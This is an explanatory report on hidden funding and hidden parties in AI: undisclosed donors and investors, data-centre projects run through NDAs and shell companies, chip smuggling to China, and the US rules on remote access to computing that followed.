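In the best-documented donation case, the recipient hid the donor. The financier Jeffrey Epstein gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) $850,000 in ten gifts between 2002 and 2017, according to a report by the law firm Goodwin Procter that MIT commissioned and published in January 2020. The first gift, of $100,000, supported the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. The other nine came after Epstein's 2008 conviction for sex crimes, and $525,000 of that money went to the MIT Media Lab, a research centre whose work includes AI. Three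 MIT vice presidents learned of the Media Lab gifts in 2013 and allowed more, provided they stayed small and unpublicised. MIT recorded gifts as anonymous partly so that Epstein couldn't use them to repair his reputation.

The public found out in August 2019, after Epstein's arrest, when the Media Lab's director, Joi Ito, apologised for taking Epstein's money. The next month, about six years after the first gift to the lab, The New Yorker published emails about keeping the gifts anonymous, and Ito resigned. Goodwin Procter counted at least nine visits by Epstein to the campus between 2013 and 2017. He got access and company, but its report doesn't trace any research finding to him.

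The public knew that Sam Bankman-Fried, head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had invested in Anthropic, but not where the money came from. In April 2022 Anthropic announced that he had led a $580 million funding round. About $500 million of it came from his companies. FTX collapsed that November, and prosecutors said he had used customers' deposits to pay for investments, including this one. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later. FTX's customers had been helping to pay for Anthropic's AI research without knowing it, and nobody could have learned this from an accurate list of shareholders.

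Amodei has since said that he gave Bankman-Fried non-voting shares and kept him off the board. The bankruptcy also revealed some later owners. In 2024 FTX's administrators sold the stake, just under 8% of Anthropic, for about $1.3 billion in two rounds, and court papers named the buyers. The largest buyer in the first round, a company belonging to the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, agreed to pay about $500 million.

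Money can also shape how people judge an AI system. In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing models. OpenAI had paid for it, but Epoch had agreed not to disclose this until around the launch of OpenAI's o3 model. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper the same day. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known who was paying, and a contractor complained about this on the forum LessWrong in January 2025.

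Epoch then explained that OpenAI could see most of the problems and solutions, except for a set Epoch was holding back, and had promised verbally not to train on them. Epoch conceded that it should have pushed harder for permission to tell the contributors. Of these cases, this is the clearest example of a sponsor getting more than a financial return, since no other developer had that access. There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke its promise. The released version of o3 scored lower, at about 10%, when Epoch tested it in April 2025. That doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because it was a different version of the model and OpenAI may have used more computing power for its own test.

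### How the money came to light

| Hidden money | How it came out | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| Leo Group's $50 million for SpaceX shares | The investor's own regulatory filing | Months at most |
| OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath | Acknowledgement in a revised paper | Six weeks after release |
| FTX customers' deposits in Anthropic | Collapse of the company, then a trial | Seven months |
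| Hassabis's stake in Anthropic | Unnamed people talking to a newspaper | Up to five years |
| Epstein's gifts to the Media Lab | An arrest, an apology and leaked emails | Six years |
| A dozen Tomales Bay investors in SpaceX | A court unsealing an exhibit | Five to eight years |

Discovery was quick when somebody had to disclose the money, chose to, or ran out of it, but took years when it depended on insiders talking or on a lawsuit. Six cases are too few to support a firm conclusion. They also make discovery look faster than it is, because the table leaves out investors who are still hidden.

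No one has shown that hidden money changed how an AI model behaved in any of the six cases. This is only mildly reassuring, because the journalists and lawyers were looking for names and payments rather than changes in model behavior.

These cases also don't show how common hidden funding is. Kahlon's lawyers say he knows of "many" other Chinese investors in SpaceX, but nobody outside the company can check this against a full list of owners, and the court records don't establish what share of SpaceX Chinese investors held. The 170 vehicles aren't a good measure either, because they include the podcast listeners and leave out every vehicle without SpaceX in its name. Tomales Bay's investors became known because one deal went wrong and a newsroom found lawyers who would work for free. Other middlemen's lists will probably stay private if their clients never sue each other.

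## Data centres built under code names: what public records show

Building a data centre leaves more public records than holding a stake in a private fund. The builder usually needs a zoning decision and a power supply, and often wants public land or a tax break, so local officials have to meet, vote and keep files. But a project can get through much of this process before residents, or even the officials who vote on it, learn which company is behind it.

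### How a company gets a site without giving its name

Data centre developers often first approach a local economic development office through a shell company. Wisconsin Watch's *At least four local governments in Wisconsin signed data center secrecy deals* (2026) reports that the development corporation of Beaver Dam, a city of 16,000 people, signed an NDA with Balloonist LLC in December 2023 and couldn't disclose even that there was a project. In July 2024 the city council voted 12–0 for an agreement with another shell company, Degas LLC, and in November it created a special tax district to help pay for the development. Neither meeting's agenda mentioned a data centre. The public first heard of a "potential data center project" in February 2025. A news report linked it to Meta in April, and Meta confirmed its involvement in December, two years after the NDA.

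The buyer also has to secure land before it decides to build. It can pay for an option, which is a right to buy later at an agreed price, or sign a purchase that takes effect only if the project goes ahead. *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (Kainz, 2025), an NBC News investigation, describes conditional sales in Mason County, Kentucky, where the doctor turned down $10 million for his farm. Of the 20 landowners who received offers, 18 signed with a company they couldn't identify. The county's industrial development authority handles the contracts. Its director said he would like to tell people more but feared that a controversy would drive the company away.

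A code name lets officials write emails and agendas about a project without naming the company. Type Investigations, a nonprofit newsroom, found Louisiana examples in state records, including Project Gondor and Project Fast and Furious. Officials there may have to sign two non-disclosure agreements, because the state's economic development agency has a standard one and companies with large projects often bring their own. Meta required everyone in the talks about Hyperion, its site in the north-east of the state, to sign Meta's agreement.

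Shell companies have to file public records, which sometimes reveal their owners. Officials in Piqua, Ohio, had signed an NDA with J5 LLC and couldn't tell residents who owned it. Hunterbrook Media's *Meta Secretly Behind $1B Ohio Data Center Facing Community Pushback* traced J5 through its annual filing in Nevada, which gave an address at Meta's headquarters and listed a Facebook lawyer as manager. Meta didn't respond, but it's hard to think of another explanation. The evidence linking Meta to a second company, Hatchbo LLC, is much weaker. Hatchbo shares an officer with four confirmed Meta shell companies, but she works for a firm that sets up companies for clients, and Hunterbrook Media found her name on 78 of them, most with no known link to data centres.

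### Project Blue, from first approach to unmasking

Reporters have obtained documents covering Project Blue, a data centre campus on 290 acres outside Tucson, Arizona, almost from its start. On 1 March 2023, Pima County's procurement director signed a non-disclosure agreement with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. AZ Luminaria (2025), a local news site that later obtained the agreement, reports that the county promised to keep the company's name secret for five years or until the project was complete. The county couldn't tell even its own staff unless the law required it. It could still answer public records requests, but only after giving Amazon ten days' notice so that the company could ask a court to block the release. According to the Arizona Daily Star, the text of the agreement refers to an "undisclosed counterparty", although Amazon's name is at the top of the document.

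In June 2024 the county signed another NDA, this time with IPI Management LLC, a Delaware company that the Arizona Daily Star identifies as one of the project's financial backers. A year later, the company named publicly was the developer, Beale Infrastructure. Pima County's *Supervisors approve billion-dollar development deal with data center provider* (2025) announced on 17 June that the county's supervisors had voted 3–2 to sell the land to Beale for a project worth more than $3.6 billion. The formal buyer was a Beale subsidiary, Humphrey's Peak, which passed the contract to an affiliate called Bobcat B1 LLC in December, according to KGUN 9, a Tucson television station.

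The county had correctly named Beale as the buyer, but residents wanted to know who would run the data centres. On 7 July 2025 AZ Luminaria asked the county for emails and memos about the project, and two weeks later it published a one-page county profile from 2023 with the sentence "Project Blue is Amazon Web Services (AWS)." This was five weeks after the vote on the land and more than two years after Amazon's NDA. The county administrator said staff should have blacked out the name. Supervisor Matt Heinz told the Arizona Daily Star that the release had technically breached the NDA, but accidentally.

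Several people who had to decide on the project knew little more about it than the public did. Tucson's mayor and city manager, whose city was supposed to supply the water, said they hadn't known which company was involved. Heinz, who had voted for the sale, told Kainz he learned that the NDA covered him only when a spokesperson for the developer called to accuse him of breaking it.

In August Tucson's city council unanimously refused to annex the site, which denied the project city water. The secrecy had helped to turn people against the project, though many objected mainly to the water and electricity it would use. Beale continued outside the city limits with an air-cooled design. Beale said there was "no company behind Project Blue other than Beale Infrastructure", and AWS said it had no commitments or agreements to develop the project, according to KGUN 9. Three unnamed sources then told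 the Arizona Daily Star that Amazon had pulled out because its operations weren't compatible with air cooling, and that Beale was negotiating with Meta instead. Beale didn't immediately respond to the newspaper's questions.

These statements don't contradict the 2023 profile. A company can be a project's intended operator for two years without signing a contract with the developer. The profile is evidence of whom the county was dealing with in 2023, but it is a poor guide to who will use the buildings. Arizona's utility regulator approved the power agreement 4–1 in December 2025 (Axios, *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County*, 2025). A year later Beale was building the campus and thought it could finish the first phase by the end of 2028 (Kunichoff, *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply*, 2026).

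The profile also did not link the site to any AI model. County staff wrote that the company wanted a new "Availability Zone" for data storage, according to This Is Tucson. Amazon uses that term for a group of data centres that serves its cloud customers, who may use them to train AI models or for unrelated work such as payroll.

Other requests for records failed or succeeded only after a lawsuit. Kentucky lets officials withhold documents about where a business may locate if its interest isn't yet public, and they used this exemption to refuse requests from Kainz's newsroom and a Mason County resident. Boondoggle's *REVEALED* recounts how a citizens' group in Maryland had to sue before a judge made Frederick County hand over its communications with Amazon. In Saint Charles, Missouri, the backers of a 440-acre project remained unidentified. They filed under the name Spark Innovations LLC and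 withdrew after protests, and residents suspected that a large technology company was behind the project.

### How common these agreements are

Kainz and NBC News reviewed more than 30 data centre proposals in 14 states. In a majority, local officials had signed NDAs and worked with what appeared to be shell companies. The article gives no exact count and doesn't explain how the reporters chose the proposals. If they started from local disputes, they would have found more secrecy than usual, because secrecy can cause disputes. The review is good evidence that the practice is widespread, but it can't be used to estimate the share of all proposals that involve it.

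Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington in Virginia, and his students used the state's freedom of information law to ask local governments for their agreements with data centre developers. They began around Fredericksburg, as Uphaus describes in *Local Jurisdictions Have Signed Non-Disclosure Agreements with Data Center Companies*. They later covered 31 Virginia localities with existing or proposed data centres and found non-disclosure agreements in 25.

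Bonds thinks the true number is higher, because localities may withhold NDAs that they don't define as public records. One county near Fredericksburg was largely unresponsive. But the count may also include a few NDAs that Amazon signed for warehouses rather than data centres. Most of the agreements in the first round identified the developer, though some of the names, such as Potomac-Stafford Land Company, wouldn't tell a resident much. Only two counties had an agreement in which the company's name was missing or blacked out.

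Wisconsin Watch examined all seven major data centre projects pending in Wisconsin in January 2026, rather than a sample. Local governments or their development agencies had signed NDAs for four of them. Seven projects are too few to say much about other states, but they show that a count of NDAs is only a rough measure of secrecy. Janesville signed an NDA two months after telling the public about its project. DeForest signed none, but its staff were planning with the developer about seven months before they announced anything.

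The largest number comes from Louisiana. The Gulf States Newsroom and Type Investigations requested records from the state's economic development agency and by March 2026 had found at least 50 officials who had signed NDAs since Governor Jeff Landry took office in early 2024. By August the count was at least 54 agreements signed by elected officials, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs*. The count doesn't show how often data centre developers ask for secrecy, because the agreements cover every kind of project, including a steel mill and a golf tournament, and nobody has counted the deals made without one. There has been a change in policy, though, since no elected official had signed an NDA with the agency in the previous governor's last four years.

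### What the secrecy is for

Developers have reasons for secrecy besides land prices and rivals. Stacie McDonald, whose firm helps developers communicate with residents, told Saxena (2026), in *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?*, that an NDA keeps nearby towns competing for a project from learning which properties the developer is considering. Developers also want to keep possible tenants and financing plans confidential.

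Wes Cummins is chief executive of Applied Digital, which is building a $3.6 billion campus in Boyce, Louisiana. He gave a different reason for NDAs in an NPR interview republished by Michigan Public. Plans for a new campus may move the company's share price, so an official who knows about them and buys shares could break insider trading law without realising it. An NDA puts that official on notice. This argument is reasonable for a company of Applied Digital's size but weaker for Amazon, which expects to spend about $220 billion in 2026, because a campus like Project Blue is a small part of its plans. Cummins would like to move away from NDAs because they feel "sneaky to people".

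Susan Bourgeois, who heads Louisiana's development agency, argues that NDAs make government more open internally, since she can bring mayors and legislators into talks earlier if they've promised not to leak. The attorney of Mason County similarly says that signing is the only way for elected officials to stay informed. They may both be right about officials, but in Shreveport, a resident asked her mayor and state legislators about a rumoured data centre, and none of them answered because they had all signed NDAs. She found out when the governor announced a $12 billion Amazon project.

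Bourgeois also told Type Investigations that a company scouting several states doesn't want Louisiana to know what Mississippi is offering. Pat Garofalo, a critic of corporate subsidies who writes the Boondoggle newsletter, thinks governments that can't compare offers bid more than they need to, as they did in 2018 when Amazon made every city and state competing for its second headquarters sign an NDA. The interests of the company and taxpayers do seem to conflict here.

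West Feliciana Parish, also in Louisiana, is getting a $10 billion data centre without any non-disclosure agreements (NDAs). Parish president Kenny Havard chose not to use them, and the parish posted the land appraisals, the water and power agreements and the signed contract on its website. Havard told NPR that he would accept an NDA only for a company's proprietary information. One parish's experience doesn't show that every developer would agree to this, and some may have gone elsewhere. Openness hasn't ended the opposition. Residents can look up the tax breaks, but they still worry about them, as well as about water and noise.

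Much of the disagreement is about timing. Tricia Braun, who leads the data centre industry's coalition in Wisconsin, defends confidentiality early in a project but told Wisconsin Watch that the public should hear about it once it is ready for elected officials to consider approvals. In Beaver Dam, the council had already voted twice by the time residents heard about the project there.

### Pledges and limits in 2026

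Microsoft promised in March 2026 to stop using NDAs with local governments. Amazon followed on 2 October, a day after Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, asked it and three other companies for copies of their agreements. OpenAI made its promise on 5 November, two days after voters in several states elected candidates who wanted to restrict data centres. However, the company told Bass (*OpenAI promises greater transparency in data centre deals after backlash*, 2026) that it had planned the announcement before the results. Google has joined them, according to Focal News' *Amazon, Microsoft, Google to end NDAs with local governments on data centers* (2026).

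Amazon's pledge to stop using NDAs with local governments applies only to new agreements. Infobae's *Amazon dejará de usar acuerdos de confidencialidad con gobiernos locales* (2026), which draws on reporting by Wired, adds that the company didn't answer a question about contractors who negotiate on its behalf. The question matters because an official in Wharton County, Texas, signed an NDA about an Amazon project with a contractor, VisionFirst Advisors, rather than with Amazon itself.

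Partners such as Oracle are building and will own a large part of OpenAI's data centre infrastructure, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI调整数据中心选址政策* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters report. Saxena notes that one OpenAI project in Wisconsin still involves two confidentiality agreements between its partners and a state agency. This is probably the campus in Port Washington, where the city told Wisconsin Watch it had signed no NDA. If so, both statements are true, and anyone who checked only the city's files would have missed the agreements.

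A promise about NDAs also doesn't stop a company from using a shell company. On 3 November 2026, KJZZ's *Largest data center proposal in Arizona heads to Cochise County* (2026) named only Tombstone Resources LLC as the developer of a six-gigawatt campus, six times the planned load of Project Blue. Within three days the public knew that SpaceX was behind it (Migoya, 2026, *SpaceX proposes massive data center in Southern Arizona*). *Elon Musk picks a big name for massive AI data center* (Migoya, 2026) reports that an AI lobbyist had set up Tombstone in Wyoming that year and that the application remained in Tombstone's name. Residents learned of SpaceX's involvement about a month before the planning commission's hearing on 9 December, which was more notice than Tucson residents had.

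In September 2025 Pima County limited new NDAs to 180 days, with extensions up to two years if the supervisors approve, and required disclosure of a company's name before any vote. County lawyers reportedly concluded that the rules couldn't change older contracts. In *Another secret data center*, Ferguson (2026) reports that a year later an NDA from early 2025 was still hiding a data centre proposed near the town of Sahuarita, and that the supervisors were considering a letter asking companies to accept the new time limits voluntarily. The Arizona Daily Star then used a records request to identify the landowner and the plans for what seems to be the same project, an eight-building campus called Project Gravel (*New 160-acre data center proposed in Sahuarita*). The documents didn't reveal who would operate it.

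In August 2026 Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, banned NDAs on data centre projects for the agencies he oversees. The ban doesn't cover counties and townships, where many of these agreements originate. Legislators in other states have proposed wider bans. In January, Wisconsin Watch found bills against data centre NDAs in Florida, Michigan, New Jersey and Wisconsin, and narrower or more general ones in Georgia and New York. In August, Michigan Public reported bills in Michigan, Oklahoma, Kentucky and Ohio, and mentioned no state that had passed one.

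### The builder and the user

Knowing who built a data centre may settle little for its neighbours, because the company's name doesn't tell them what it is running on the site. Everyone knew that Elon Musk's company xAI had built Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, and the dispute there was about its gas turbines. According to environmental advocates cited by Hunterbrook Media, xAI ran as many as 35 of them for several months without air quality permits. It later obtained a permit for 15 and has promised to stay within pollution limits.

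The user of Colossus 1 has also changed. xAI built the data centre to train Grok, but KJZZ's *Planned mega data center in Cochise County revealed as SpaceX's Colossus 3* (2026) reports that SpaceX now owns it and leases it to Anthropic to train Claude. Identifying the builder when the site opened would therefore not reveal whose model trains there now.

For a year or two, land and permit records usually do not show who is building AI infrastructure. Even after every name is public, they contain little about what any model is for. A planning file can identify a building's owner, but the contract for the computers inside is usually private.

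## Hidden buyers and users of AI chips: court files and the rules that followed

The people who use a data centre's chips may be on another continent. The US government wants to know who they are because it has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. A Chinese developer can get round the restrictions by having somebody buy chips under another name and ship them to China without a licence, which is smuggling. It can also pay to use chips that stay in a country such as Malaysia, and until November 2026 lawyers generally thought this was legal.

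Either way, the name on the order may not be the end user's. Smuggling cases show most clearly how this works, because prosecutors can get messages and bank records that journalists rarely see. But the court files mostly contain one side's allegations.

### False names on the order

In November 2025 prosecutors in Florida charged four people with sending Nvidia chips to China through a Tampa company called Janford Realtor. Despite its name, the company had allegedly never handled a property deal. Two of the defendants controlled it, and another, who ran an electronics business in Alabama, allegedly supplied chips. Prosecutors said that 400 A100 chips reached China between October 2024 and January 2025, and that investigators stopped two later shipments of newer models. About $3.9 million had come from China by wire. These accusations were untested when prosecutors announced them.

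A sale from one American company to another isn't an export, so it needs no export licence, and the main safeguard is the seller's willingness to question the buyer. An estate agent's order for hundreds of AI chips ought to prompt questions. But if the seller was part of the scheme, as prosecutors allege, requiring more paperwork about the customer wouldn't have helped.

In a similar case in Texas, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling in October 2025, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas' *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, using shipping papers that misdescribed the goods and the recipients. More than $50 million came from China. Prosecutors charged two other men in related schemes. They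 allege that one used straw buyers, who claimed that the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no licence, and that his workers then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a nonexistent company, "Sandkyan".

Two orders in the name of Thai companies failed before anything was shipped. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, Tommy Shad English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a California hardware company in October 2023, supposedly for a firm in Thailand. 600 of the servers contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. English signed a certificate that the servers weren't going to China, and he paid more than $20 million in January 2024.

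Then he asked the hardware company to copy two associates into an email thread about its compliance review. The company noticed that one of them had a business in China and that nobody from the Thai firm was on the thread, which it called "odd". In February the chip maker tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand, and the sale fell through. In April English allegedly tried again with a new certificate and an order for 500 servers through another Thai company, but that order also failed.

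The certificates did little here, since someone willing to smuggle chips will also sign a false form. The chip maker didn't rely on the hardware company's paperwork and looked for the customer itself, which seems to have worked. The alleged conspirators were also careless. In one group chat, English wrote about the company details a supplier wanted, "I fake these weeks ago." Prosecutors charged English, Stanley Yi Zheng and Matthew Kelly in March 2026. The charges were accusations at that point, and the law presumes all three innocent.

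The largest case concerns Super Micro Computer, or Supermicro, a California server maker. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw and two others with diverting servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia that had bought about $2.5 billion worth of them. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went on to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. The defendants allegedly set out dummy servers with serial-number labels to satisfy inspectors. Supermicro was not a defendant, and the charges, like those in Florida, had not been tested in court when prosecutors announced them. If the account is right, dummy servers can fool inspectors who visit a warehouse, at least when nobody switches the machines on.

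By November 2026 US authorities had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). These schemes may well be clumsier than the ones investigators have not found.

### When the chips stay abroad

A developer that rents chips abroad doesn't need to smuggle them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that its rules didn't cover providing computing capacity over the internet. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that US controls therefore didn't stop data centres from serving customers in countries where exporting the chips themselves required a licence.

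In October 2023 BIS restricted exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) points out that the rule didn't expressly cover a Chinese company that only rented the chips. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the largest importers of AI chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told Pak (*U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*, 2026) that companies there could legally buy the chips and rent them to Chinese firms.

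Some Chinese customers hid anyway. Mint's *Chinese AI firms use foreign data centres for chips*, which carries a 2025 Wall Street Journal report, describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 15 hard drives each. The drives held 80 terabytes of training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips and planned to build a model there and take it home.

The employer had first used the data centre in 2024 through a Singaporean subsidiary. Late that year Nvidia and its vendors began to audit end users more strictly, and the data centre asked the employer to work through a Malaysian company instead. Both thought this might attract less scrutiny, so the employer registered one in Kuala Lumpur. Nothing in the account shows that they broke the law. They seem to have wanted to avoid awkward questions from a supplier, so an investigator who finds a shell company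 behind a set of chips can't conclude from that alone that anyone smuggled them.

### Megaspeed

The most disputed case is Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware and rented out computing power. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* traces it to an offshore unit that 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing firm with state investors, created in Singapore in 2023. Megaspeed later separated from 7Road. The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* names Swiftdata as its parent and lists subsidiaries in Malaysia and Thailand. The controlling shareholder is Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, according to CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*.

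The separation from 7Road mattered legally because the 2023 rule applied to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China. The rule would have covered a subsidiary of 7Road, but an independent Singaporean company could buy the chips as long as they weren't for a Chinese company. Nvidia denied in 2025 that Megaspeed had any ties to China.

The people on the register may not have run the company by themselves. Monitorul de Galati's *Megaspeed, investigată de autoritățile americane pentru posibilul transfer ilegal de cipuri Nvidia* cites Wall Street Journal sources who say that Li Ming, a Chinese citizen close to Alice Huang, had a large say in its business. Li is on bail in Singapore, accused of lying to Supermicro about who was buying its servers and where they were going. Those charges don't mention Megaspeed.

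Estimates of Megaspeed's purchases differ. The New York Times put them at about $2 billion in 2025, while *The unfolding Jensen Huang scandal* (Silberling, 2026) gives $4.8 billion over two years. In December 2026, Reuters described 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion, according to Mint's *Inside Megaspeed’s $13.3 billion AI deals*. The approvals cover customers' deposits, data-centre agreements and loans as well as equipment orders, so subtracting the value of the machines in Megaspeed's known data centres from the $13.3 billion would not show how much equipment is missing.

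In September 2024 a BIS inspector visited Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia and saw more direct signs that the company was not using everything it had imported. *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic summary of the New York Times' reporting, says that Nvidia equipment was still in its original boxes, and that US officials worried somebody would ship it elsewhere after the inspection. They suspected that some chips had already gone to China but had no conclusive evidence. The boxes alone prove little, because a growing data centre may receive its chips before it has the power or racks for them. A second visit to check whether the same machines were running would have been more informative.

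The evidence that Megaspeed dealt with a large Chinese company is much stronger. Corporate records show that Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, owns the Singaporean company Apex Enterprise Solutions through the Cayman Islands. A person familiar with the matter told CNA that Apex paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for computing capacity in Southeast Asia. In June 2024 Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix pledged equipment to Apex as security.

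Mint's *Nvidia Blackwell's $3.6 billion deals* describes two entries in the papers that Reuters saw, a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and an order of $1.52 billion for 440. Both come to about $3.45 million per system, which is too much for an ordinary eight-chip server and closer to the price of a full rack of 72 chips. If the deposit covered most of the cost of the machines, Alibaba's subsidiary was in effect paying for hardware that Megaspeed would own. That is a guess from two numbers, and CNA's source says such prepayments are common in the industry.

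The papers don't identify who finally used the computing power, or show that a Chinese company logged in remotely or that any hardware reached China. Alibaba says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips. This is a denial of smuggling, but it doesn't address renting. In a letter described in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, Senator Maria Cantwell cites reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained models on advanced Nvidia chips abroad.

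Nvidia's own checks are now part of the inquiry. The company put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, the same month American and Singaporean officials inspected the firm and interviewed Alice Huang. But Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months, either from Nvidia or through third parties, according to a New York Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia says the Commerce Department permitted the shipments. If so, the government was at least partly responsible for the failure. If the chips came through third parties, banning Megaspeed by name did little to stop its subsidiary from buying them.

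Several inquiries were open at the end of November 2026. Commerce began one in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. The two departments issued a joint statement in mid-November 2026 but announced no charges against Megaspeed. On 23 November Commerce put Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies on its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to send them American technology and probably won't get one. Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens* notes that a listing doesn't prove a crime. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. Singapore's authorities opened their own investigation but have been more cautious than the Americans, citing insufficient evidence.

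House Democrats are also examining whether Nvidia influenced how Commerce handled the case. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after reports of an affair with Alice Huang, who is not related to him, and returned to the job on 23 November. Some US officials suspect her of spying for China, others doubt the evidence, and China calls the accusation groundless. The relationship matters to the chip inquiry if it made Nvidia less careful about a customer, but there is no public proof that it did. Bloomberg has reported that Nvidia's top lawyer asked a senior Commerce official during the 2025 investigation whether the administration had played a role in detaining Alice Huang.

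### Earlier plans for customer checks

The US government had considered customer checks for rented computing power well before the Megaspeed scandal. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers. The proposal defined a customer's beneficial owner as anyone who held at least 25% of it or exercised substantial control over it. If five partners held 20% each, none would reach the ownership threshold, but the one who ran the company should still count because of the control test. Providers would also have had to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

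The proposal stalled and was still a draft when *Managing the Risks of China's Access to U.S. Data* (Harrell, 2025) listed it among recent U.S. measures against Chinese technology. The customer checks had an older legal basis, but the requirement to report training runs was based on President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

Congress considered the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce clear authority to control the use of American chips over the internet. BIS had argued for the bill, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The bill had not become law by mid-November 2026.

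In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China. The licence conditions in the Federal Register (2026) require an independent laboratory to examine each shipment before it leaves the United States. They also require the recipient to screen its own customers so that barred parties can't use the chips remotely.

### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the chip restrictions. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect on 19 November 2026 even though the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027.

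A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if it knows that the data centre gives certain foreign companies a combined total of more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran.

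A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Dividing 12 million by 15,832 gives 757.96, so 758 of these chips exceed the threshold. National Law Review did the same sum for other hardware:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
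|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 |

This threshold is low. If the 300 servers in Malaysia held eight H100s each, the engineers' employer was using about three times the threshold. If Apex's 440 systems were GB200 racks, that order alone was about 95 times the threshold. New York's and California's laws on frontier developers can apply once a training run exceeds 10^26 operations. Computing with 16-bit numbers at 40% of their top speed, 758 H100s would take roughly ten years to do that many. So the rule also covers customers who could only fine-tune a model or run one that somebody else had trained.

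"Knowledge" here includes awareness that something is highly probable, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). BIS expects a supplier to obtain details of the data centre's own customer checks, including whether a Chinese company or person directly or indirectly owns or controls any of the customers. BIS says this should stop companies from escaping the rule through restructurings and spin-offs, and presumably has cases like Megaspeed's separation from 7Road in mind. If the data centre won't or can't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

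The duties continue after delivery. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers who ship without a licence must warn the recipient that a later change to a restricted use needs BIS's permission. The data centre must apply for that permission itself, even if it had no part in the original purchase. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold need a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days from the start of the rule, to continue.

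Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customers are. Recipients with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports that name the parties, their ultimate parents and any additional end users. The licence requirement may matter more than the TPP threshold. Under the old rules, a supplier who believed a false certificate could ship servers to Thailand without asking the government. Now a supplier filling an order like English's would have to apply to BIS, and officials could look for the Thai company themselves.

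BIS also argues that some past rentals were illegal. It says the 2023 phrase "for an entity" always covered chips for a data centre where a Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than 50% of the computing power, and chips that such a company had bought directly or indirectly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS now advises companies that broke this requirement to turn themselves in. If a court agreed with BIS, Apex's prepayments could matter, because a customer who funds the hardware closely resembles an indirect buyer.

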